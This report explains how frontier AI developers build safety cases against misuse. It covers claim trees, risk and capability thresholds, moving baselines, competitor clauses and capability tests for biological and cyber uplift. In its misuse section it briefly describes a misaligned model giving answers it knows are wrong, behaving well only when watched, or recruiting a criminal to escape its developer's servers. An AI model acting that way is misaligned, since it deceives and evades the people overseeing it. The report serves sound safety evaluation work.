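# Safety cases against misuse: how a developer can show that a frontier AI system is safe to release

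## What a safety case is and why AI developers began to write them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually because regulators required them. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have worked on applying the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

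Before each release, the developer of a frontier AI model has to decide whether to let the public use it. If some people might use it to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, the developer's own confidence is a poor reason to release it. Test results alone would not convince a sceptical outsider who did not build the model and earns nothing from it, because the outsider can ask why each result matters and what it leaves out. In a safety case, the developer tries to answer those questions in writing before the release, in an order that a critic can follow.

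### Definition and parts

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), the ministry's guidance for its project teams, quotes the definition as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Under the standard, the case should be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and it covers only one application in one environment. A case for a chatbot that the developer monitors therefore does not cover the same model offered as a free download.

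In this tradition, a system can be "safe" and still carry some risk. The ministry wants evidence that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Under that British legal principle, an operator must reduce a risk unless the money and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) explains.

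*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. They must concern outcomes, such as a limit on the risk, rather than methods, such as a promise to use the best tests. The arguments are the claims that connect the evidence to the objectives. The evidence can be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of company procedures. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the system, which protections are running and when the case expires.

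Their own sketch of an AI safety case concerns a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability red lines. The evidence listed is capability tests, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack the system on the developer's behalf), the expert advice behind the red lines, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The sketch allows for one year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

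Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and rightly do not vouch for its soundness. None of the tests listed could yield a probability as small as one in ten million, so the case would have to rely almost entirely on argument to get from the test results to the objective. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use softer objectives, either a qualitative statement that the risk is acceptable or a stand-in for risk such as a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are required.

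### A claim tree, and how engineers draw it

The argument in a safety case has the shape of a tree. At the top stands the top-level claim, the single statement that the whole case is meant to establish. Below it come narrower claims, and at the bottom the evidence. A much simplified tree for a passenger lift might look like this:

```
CLAIM: This lift is safe enough to carry up to eight people
in this office block, given a service every month.
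|
|  STRATEGY: take each way the lift could badly hurt someone
|
+-- CLAIM: The car will not fall.
|     +-- CLAIM: The ropes will hold a full car.
|     |      EVIDENCE: load test; monthly rope inspections
|     +-- CLAIM: If the ropes break, the brake will grip the rails.
|            EVIDENCE: drop test on this lift
|
+-- CLAIM: Nobody can step into an empty shaft.
|      EVIDENCE: test of the door lock on every floor
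|
+-- CLAIM: People stuck in the car can get help.
       EVIDENCE: alarm test; timed rescue drill
```

At each fork, a reviewer checks whether the lower claims together imply the one above, and whether the evidence supports the claim it is attached to. In this tree, the lower claims are incomplete because none of them covers fire. The drop test also doesn't fully support its claim, because it shows only that the brake gripped once, on the day of the test, and the claim covers any day on which the ropes might break.

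The tree can also include probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the ropes break once in 10,000 years of service and that the brake then fails one time in 1,000. The probability that the car falls in a given year is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. But the one in 1,000 must be the brake's failure rate on days when the ropes break. If the neglect that frays the ropes also jams the brake, one in 1,000 is far too low, and so is the product. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards can underestimate the risk in the same way.

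Engineers often draw such trees in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles mark claims (called goals), parallelograms mark strategies and circles mark items of evidence. The parallelogram is useful because the writer has to state in it a step that is easy to miss in ordinary prose, such as concluding that a lift is safe because its ropes and doors are sound. A reviewer can then point to that step and ask whether falls, open shafts and trapped passengers are all the ways a lift can hurt someone.

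### From nuclear licensing to other industries

After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the British Parliament passed a Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and revised it in 1965. The legislation set up a licensing scheme and the requirement to produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the 1965 act. Under the licence conditions applied by Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, licensees must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

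Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters of their own, as Sujan and colleagues recount. The offshore industry did so after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the public inquiry that followed. Regulations introduced them on the railways in 1994, partly because of the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and partly because privatisation was splitting one national operator into many companies that had to coordinate their safety arrangements. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its standard in 1996. Aviation adopted them only in part. Air traffic services use them to win regulatory approval, but civil aircraft, which have one of the best safety records anywhere, do not need one to be certified.

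The adopters were moving away from checklists, in which the regulator writes specific technical requirements and the operator shows that the plant meets each one. If the requirements omit a hazard, a plant can meet all of them and still be dangerous. With a safety case, the regulator sets the goal and the operator must show that the plant meets it, using whatever methods suit the plant. For example, a lift inspector with a checklist measures the rope and ticks a box, whereas a safety case requires the owner to explain why this rope is strong enough for this load. Saying that the rope meets the standard is only the start of that explanation.

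A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe a working assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore has to make a convincing case, and a thin one is not enough even if a reviewer finds no fault in it.

Fixed rules are easier to check and apply evenly than safety cases, which take time, expertise and judgement to review. A confident safety case can also be wrong, as Haddon-Cave found with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft and recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Buhl and colleagues nonetheless judge that safety cases suit frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which exact rules would make a model safe, developers understand their models better than regulators do, and the few companies at the frontier have the resources for the work. They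 would still add fixed rules where the risks are better understood.

### The move to AI

By early 2024 several proposals called for AI developers to provide evidence of safety without specifying what would count. A California bill, for instance, called for a "positive safety determination". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a procedure to fill this gap. The developer defines the system and the decision to be made, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and justifies assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. The developer then breaks the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts together. The paper also proposed four families of safety argument: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the AI reliably behaves well, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for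 its safety.

Two months later, the companies made promises that called for this kind of argument. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British government published on 21 May, they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, sixteen companies signed at the outset, and they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A company that makes such a promise needs a way to show that it has kept the promise for a particular model. The company's general policy, which the field calls a safety framework, cannot show this because it covers all the company's models. Buhl and colleagues wrote in October that a safety case applies the framework to a single system and also has to defend the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe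 enough.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced a programme of research on safety cases in August 2024. It noted that Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in its early plans for more capable models, and that one of Google DeepMind's protection levels called for a safety case checked by a red team. The programme first focused on the risk of people losing control of an AI system, but in November 2024 AISI published a template that applies directly to misuse. It sets out how to argue that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

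Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (February 2025) that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI were not yet possible. The open questions they listed included how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as something the company was building towards.

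Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older discipline of safety engineering, object that AI safety cases use the name without much of the practice. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions from the first design onwards, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. In much of the AI literature, they say, the argument starts when the model is finished and rests on testers having found nothing wrong. This criticism is fair to many of the published sketches, but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to draft the argument during training and keep updating it after release, though they give this advice little space.

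### Misuse, and three ways to argue against it

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who intends the harm. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has the model help with something harmful, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. The two can occur together, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it escape the developer's servers.

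The distinction matters because the evidence differs. A red team can imitate a human attacker, and the developer can make the test harder by telling the team exactly how the protections work. It is harder to test a model that might behave well only while it suspects it is being watched. This report covers misuse, chiefly for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The simplest safety case against misuse is that the model cannot give meaningful help to someone trying to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case. The developer works out what such a person would need from the model, then tests the model on tasks that stand in for that work, since nobody can run a test that causes the real harm. If the model fails even when testers do their best to elicit the ability, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. The argument does not depend on any safeguard, so it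 still holds if the model is stolen. It can be wrong if the stand-in tasks miss something important, or if a determined user gets more out of the model than the testers did. A developer who keeps making models more capable will also eventually build one that can do the tasks, and the argument will not apply to that model.

For a model that does have dangerous abilities, the developer can argue that safeguards keep bad actors from using them. Shah and colleagues describe layers of protection: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for people who try anyway, restricting some uses to vetted customers, and securing the model against theft. Red teams then attack these safeguards. The conclusion depends on how hard they are for the red teams to get through, and on whether real attackers, who may be more numerous and more patient, would find it easier. Shah and colleagues acknowledge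 that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that nobody has a settled way to turn that difficulty into an amount of risk. The safeguard argument also spans more than one of the families that Clymer and colleagues proposed, since they count a model's own resistance to manipulation as good behaviour and monitoring as outside control, and in a misuse case the two usually have to work together.

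A developer can also accept that bad actors will get the model's help and argue that society can absorb the harm. Shah and colleagues list the measures this argument would rest on under "societal readiness", though they do not treat it as a separate kind of safety case. Their example is using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a capable model finds little left to exploit. The argument suits cyberattacks better than biological ones, because a software fix can reach many machines within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. The developer depends on other people to put the defences in place, and a hospital that has not installed the patch is still exposed. Even so, this may be the only argument left for a capable model whose trained parameters are public, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away and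 run the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

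## Deciding what has to be shown: threats, limits and the point of comparison

Whichever argument a developer chooses, it needs a top-level claim that evidence could contradict. "The model is not dangerous in the wrong hands" will not do. A reader cannot tell from it whose hands the developer has in mind, how much harm counts as dangerous, or whether a search engine would be just as bad. A usable claim might read:

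> Over the next three years, offering model M to the public through our chat service, with its safeguards running, will add no more than one in a million per year to the chance that a person or small group without specialist training carries out a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people, compared with a world with only the tools of 2023.

A critic could disprove this claim, for example by showing that untrained people regularly get past the safeguards and receive significant help. A critic could also accept the claim but object that it is too narrow because it leaves out trained biologists, cyberattacks and business customers who access the model another way.

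### Harms, attackers and products

The developer fills in such a claim from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources, and where the AI model could help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into tracing the paths from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, divides the path into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker has to complete every stage, so a model that helps only with ideation leaves the other four as hard as before.

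OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that kills 60 people falls under the second document but not the first, so a safety case has to state which definition it uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises the industry's overall choice of threats, on the grounds that a focus on catastrophic misuse draws attention away from harms that current models already cause and from slow damage such as large-scale discrimination. A safety case against misuse does not resolve that criticism, and its author should not present it as showing that the model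 is safe in general.

The choice of attacker changes what the developer has to test. A lone novice lacks basic skills, so the model would have to teach them. An expert already has those skills and would gain mainly from help with something new. An organised group can hire people for routine work but may lack one rare specialist. A state has its own laboratories and is also the attacker most able to steal the model.

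The attacker also determines which safeguards matter most. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a reusable method for getting past the safeguards) than through theft.

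What a developer has to show also depends on the product. In a public chat service, the developer runs the whole system and can close an account. Customers of a programming interface build their own software around the model, and the developer may never see the people who use that software. Vetted customers may get fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that screen conversations. A safety case for those customers rests on the vetting or, in OpenAI's terms, on the claim that the people who gain access will not use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI also calls for a new assessment when it lets customers retrain a model or releases the trained parameters.

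The developer must also decide what period and range of scenarios a limit covers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a twelve-month limit would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also describe how American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. An AI developer who splits misuse into 30 narrow scenarios and allows 1 in a million for each has allowed 30 in a million overall.

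### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits expected harm, stated in terms of likelihood and severity. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and whose wording varies by company.

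| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower level | **High:** gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | **Non-novel weapons:** can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential |
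| Biology and chemistry, upper level | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat with no human involved | **Novel weapons:** lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", compared with the best models of 2023 |
| Cyberattack, lower level | **High:** removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None |
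| Cyberattack, upper level | **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |

The two lower biological levels are similar, but a model could reach one without reaching the other. OpenAI's concerns help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that helped novices produce a threat but not deploy it would be High for OpenAI and might stay below Anthropic's level. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" are also open to interpretation. If a trial found that novices succeeded 15% of the time with the model and 10% without it, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the model had reached either level.

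At the upper level, OpenAI considers a lone expert using the AI, or the AI acting without a human. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, trying to cause harm at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks in this policy, and its other two thresholds concern misaligned AI and automated research.

Developers also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*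 placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cyberattack. Anthropic attaches to each threshold an argument that any frontier developer should be able to make. For non-novel weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

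Limits can be set on risk itself instead of on capabilities, but researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, argue that comparing estimated risk with such a limit should not decide whether a model is released. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues made this point to the American standards institute NIST, whose draft guidance had recommended the comparison. Koessler and colleagues, also at GovAI, give three reasons. There are few past incidents to count, so the estimates rest on risk models and expert judgement. The information needed is divided between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. A company that wants to release a model can also choose assumptions that produce a low estimate.

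Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, so GovAI would use risk thresholds earlier in the process, to help set capability thresholds. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable, traces the paths to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk estimate can still be one of several considerations in the release decision.

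The reply is that a company with only capability thresholds still has a risk limit but has not disclosed it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) holds that developers set their risk tolerance through the safeguards they choose, in a way that leaves most outsiders unable to tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise treats each capability threshold as an implicit tolerance. It gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised only an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level of risk. Suppose a threshold permits release as long as novices gain no more than a certain amount of help. If 1,000 people would try to use that help for an attack, the threshold permits roughly a hundred times as much risk as it would if only ten people would try.

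GovAI's researchers largely accept this, and say that companies now make these choices implicitly. They differ from their critics over how much weight a poor estimate deserves. For a safety case, the critics have the stronger argument, because the developer must justify the step from "below the threshold" to "safe enough" either way, and a reviewer can dispute a rough range whose assumptions are written out.

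### Three standards of "safe enough"

With an absolute limit, the developer must keep the risk below a fixed figure, however much that costs. The hard part is choosing the figure. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators have borrowed theirs from other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million for the transport of dangerous goods in Britain to one in 100 billion for Swiss tunnels, so a borrowed limit could be 100,000 times looser or stricter depending on its source.

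Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer must keep reducing a risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Feakins and colleagues recommend the principle for AI because, if the harm from an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite, any chance of one would otherwise rule out every release. Critics say the principle is vague and stifles innovation. A developer who has taken every reasonably practicable measure may also still have a very dangerous model, so many industries combine the principle with absolute limits. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

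The third standard is that the model does not significantly increase risk over the baseline, meaning the situation without the model. Anthropic's recommended argument, that attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to succeed, falls under this standard. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could fit any of the three standards until the company explains what counts as sufficient.

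The choice can decide the outcome. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people is 100 in 100,000 per year without model M, that releasing M raises it to 102 in 100,000, and that such attacks kill 100,000 people on average.

- **No significant increase.** The risk has risen by 2%. If the developer treats anything under 5% as insignificant, M passes.
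- **As low as reasonably practicable.** A better filter would cost $1 million a year and halve the added risk, from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. On average it would prevent 1/100,000 × 100,000 deaths, or one death a year. Few regulators would call $1 million grossly disproportionate to a life, so M fails until the developer installs the filter.
- **Absolute limit.** The claim at the start of this section allows an addition of one in a million. M adds twenty times that, and with the filter still ten times, so it fails either way.

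M passes the comparison with the baseline only because the baseline is so high. If the chance of an attack without M had been one in a million, the same increase would have made an attack 21 times as likely. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise stating increases in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The moving baseline

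Marginal risk is how much a model changes risk relative to a baseline. A developer can usually estimate it more easily than total risk, and it bears directly on whether to release a particular model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, first estimates the risk in each scenario without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk language models add.

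But the world without model M could mean the world of 2021 or today's world, including every rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. OpenAI uses both. Its High threshold for biology is set relative to the tools available in 2021, but when its safety advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models.

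If the baseline includes the latest models, each release raises it for the next. Suppose the limit is 5%, as in the example, and each new model increases risk by 2% over the one before. The third release fails if the baseline is fixed at the start, because risk has risen by 6.1% in total. If the baseline moves with each release, every release passes, even though the risk has doubled after 35 of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" problem, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the industry.

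Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if an attack would not occur without "this particular model". Two companies with equally dangerous models could then each argue that the attack would still occur with the other's model, and neither model would count as critical.

A fixed baseline also has a weakness. If anyone can already download a model that gives novices all the help they need, a comparison with 2021 shows how much danger AI has added since then, but not how many attacks a developer would prevent by withholding one more model. A careful safety case would report both figures and base its top-level claim on the comparison with 2021, so that the limit cannot drift.

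### Clauses about competitors

Several companies' policies use a moving baseline, comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found such comparisons, explicit or implicit, in at least six of the thirteen published safety frameworks it counted.

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own requirements, but it must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

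Anthropic had a similar clause in 2025 and replaced it with a broader change in 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, and what benefits it expects. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

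Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger them.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard can lose a developer users and money without saving anyone. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, blocking the request achieves little. Anthropic adds that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

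Williams and colleagues answer that a company can rarely establish the facts it would need. It would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but companies struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if the company knew both facts, lowering its safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because attackers may be able to combine two models with different strengths to do what they could not do with either alone.

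Judging developers by marginal risk also creates a perverse incentive. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. With two of them, the chance of at least one disaster is 96%, and the third raises it only to 99.2%. Measured this way, the third developer looks almost harmless because the other two are so dangerous.

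Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European railways and other transport do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. Under a similar clause for AI, a rival's better safeguards would raise the standard a company had to meet. Anthropic makes a similar promise. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

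OpenAI's conditions would prevent the worst abuses if the company applied them strictly. In a safety case, though, the argument that a competitor is worse explains why a release might do little extra damage, but it cannot support a claim that the risk is low.

### Whether benefits may count

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, but acknowledges that the same abilities help attackers steal credentials and exploit weaknesses.

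The developer can include some of this benefit in the claim itself, which is about the number of successful attacks. That number falls if defenders use the model to close more flaws than attackers manage to exploit. The developer then needs evidence on the timing as well as the total, because an attacker can use a flaw on the day the model finds it, before the repair has reached everyone.

A new cancer drug is different because it does not reduce the chance of a biological attack. Koessler and colleagues would consider such benefits when setting the limit, because a society may reasonably accept more risk from something that benefits it more. They found that maritime regulators had done this systematically, using company revenue to measure benefit, but much of the value of a scientific advance never becomes revenue for anyone. Anthropic assesses the remaining risk first and then explains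 whether the benefits justify it. This order is safer because a reader can accept the risk estimate and still disagree that the benefits justify the risk.

A developer must also credit public release only with the benefits it adds to those of existing restricted access. If hospital security teams and vetted laboratories can already use the model's full abilities, their gains do not count in favour of opening those abilities to everyone else.

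## Showing that the model cannot help enough: tests of dangerous capabilities

Once a developer has chosen a capability threshold, the most direct safety case is to show that the model stays below it even with every safeguard switched off. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out this inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI published in November 2024. The template covers every step from the main claim down to the test scores, and most of these steps also fit biological weapons.

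### From the main claim to a test score

At the top stands the claim that the deployed model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep the claim qualitative because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably, and they leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable. In simplified form, the tree looks like this:

```
CLAIM: The deployed model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
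|
+-- CLAIM: It poses none through new kinds of attack.
|      EVIDENCE: monitoring; plans for revising the case
|      and for taking the model offline
|
+-- CLAIM: It poses none through familiar kinds of attack.
    |
    |  STRATEGY: take the easiest routes to serious harm
    |
    +-- CLAIM: It cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an
        apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure.
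        |
        |  STRATEGY: use practice tasks in place of real attacks
        |
        +-- CLAIM: The tasks and pass marks are good stand-ins.
        |      EVIDENCE: expert opinion; scores of real people
        |
        +-- CLAIM: The model scores below the pass marks.
        |      EVIDENCE: test results; independent review
        |
        +-- CLAIM: The testers got the most out of the model.
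               EVIDENCE: records of what they tried
```

Developers can list and test for the kinds of attack they know from experience, but not for kinds that no one has invented yet. Instead, the developer promises to watch for new kinds, revise the safety case when one appears and, in an emergency, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm could happen before anyone responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. A developer also cannot take a stolen or freely downloadable model offline, so this branch of the argument, unlike the rest, no longer holds if the model is stolen.

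For familiar attacks, the developer describes each one as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model "cannot uplift" this person if, with its help, they still perform worse than the next class of attacker up (a "cybersecurity apprentice", in the template's terms). The developer need not test every combination, but Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities.

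The template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks. In each exercise, the test-taker has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the exercises by checking whether the test-taker found the string. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.

The developer should base the pass marks on human performance. Ideally, it has non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only a search engine, to learn what score corresponds to what level of skill. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead a developer to choose tasks on which its model does badly, and they suggest having outsiders check the choice.

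The testers then decide whether to let the AI work alone, give it occasional hints, or have people use it through a chat window. Tests of the AI alone are needed even when the threat is a human attacker, because an attacker with some skill could build the model into a program that runs many steps unaided and achieve more that way than by chatting.

Finally, the testers have to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation. The most thorough elicitation involves trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, writing software that lets it plan and retry, and training it further on worked examples. The testers stop when they know of nothing else that would reliably improve the results by a large amount. How thorough they need to be depends on the attacker, since a beginner is unlikely to retrain a model and a state might do it better than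 the developer.

### Why failing an easier task should count

The template relies on one inference throughout. In general form:

1. If the model could do the real task, it would score above the pass mark on an easier one.
2. The model scores below the pass mark on the easier task.
3. Therefore the model cannot do the real task.

The logic is sound, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two statements. Test results bear only on the second. The first is a judgement about how two tasks relate, and a developer cannot check it by repeating the proxy task.

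If a model fails an easy test of some skill, a developer can reasonably conclude that it would also fail at a harmful task that demands more of that skill. But the model may have scored badly because the testers missed the right way to prompt it, and an attacker may be able to cause the same harm without the tested skill.

The first statement is most secure when the proxy task is the real task with difficulties removed. A capture-the-flag exercise is easier than a real attack in that it has a known solution and usually no defender. It can still be harder in other ways, because an AI working alone in a test has nobody to correct its mistakes, whereas a real attacker can step in whenever the AI gets stuck and discard any number of failed attempts.

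### GPT-6 Astra at the High level in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, contains an inability argument about biological weapons. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its High level, which concerns help for novices, but not its Critical level, which covers help for experts with new threats and engineering that the AI does alone. OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards for novices and claims inability only at the Critical level. It uses this claim to justify keeping the safeguards it requires at High rather than strengthening them.

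At the High level, OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, including the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. It ran four tests of that skill:

| Test | Expert score used as threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
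| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

For the last test, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result. The test-taker had to find what went wrong. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other PhD experts and set the threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Astra scored 12 points higher. The thresholds for virology and published protocols are also roughly the 80th percentile of experts. For tacit knowledge, the threshold is the combined score of the most common expert answer to each question.

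Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after the correction for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested early versions for OpenAI and also found that Astra had strong laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 57.8% of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test correctly, compared with about 22% for expert virologists. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen at the time. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two other knowledge tests, and it scored six points lower on one of them.

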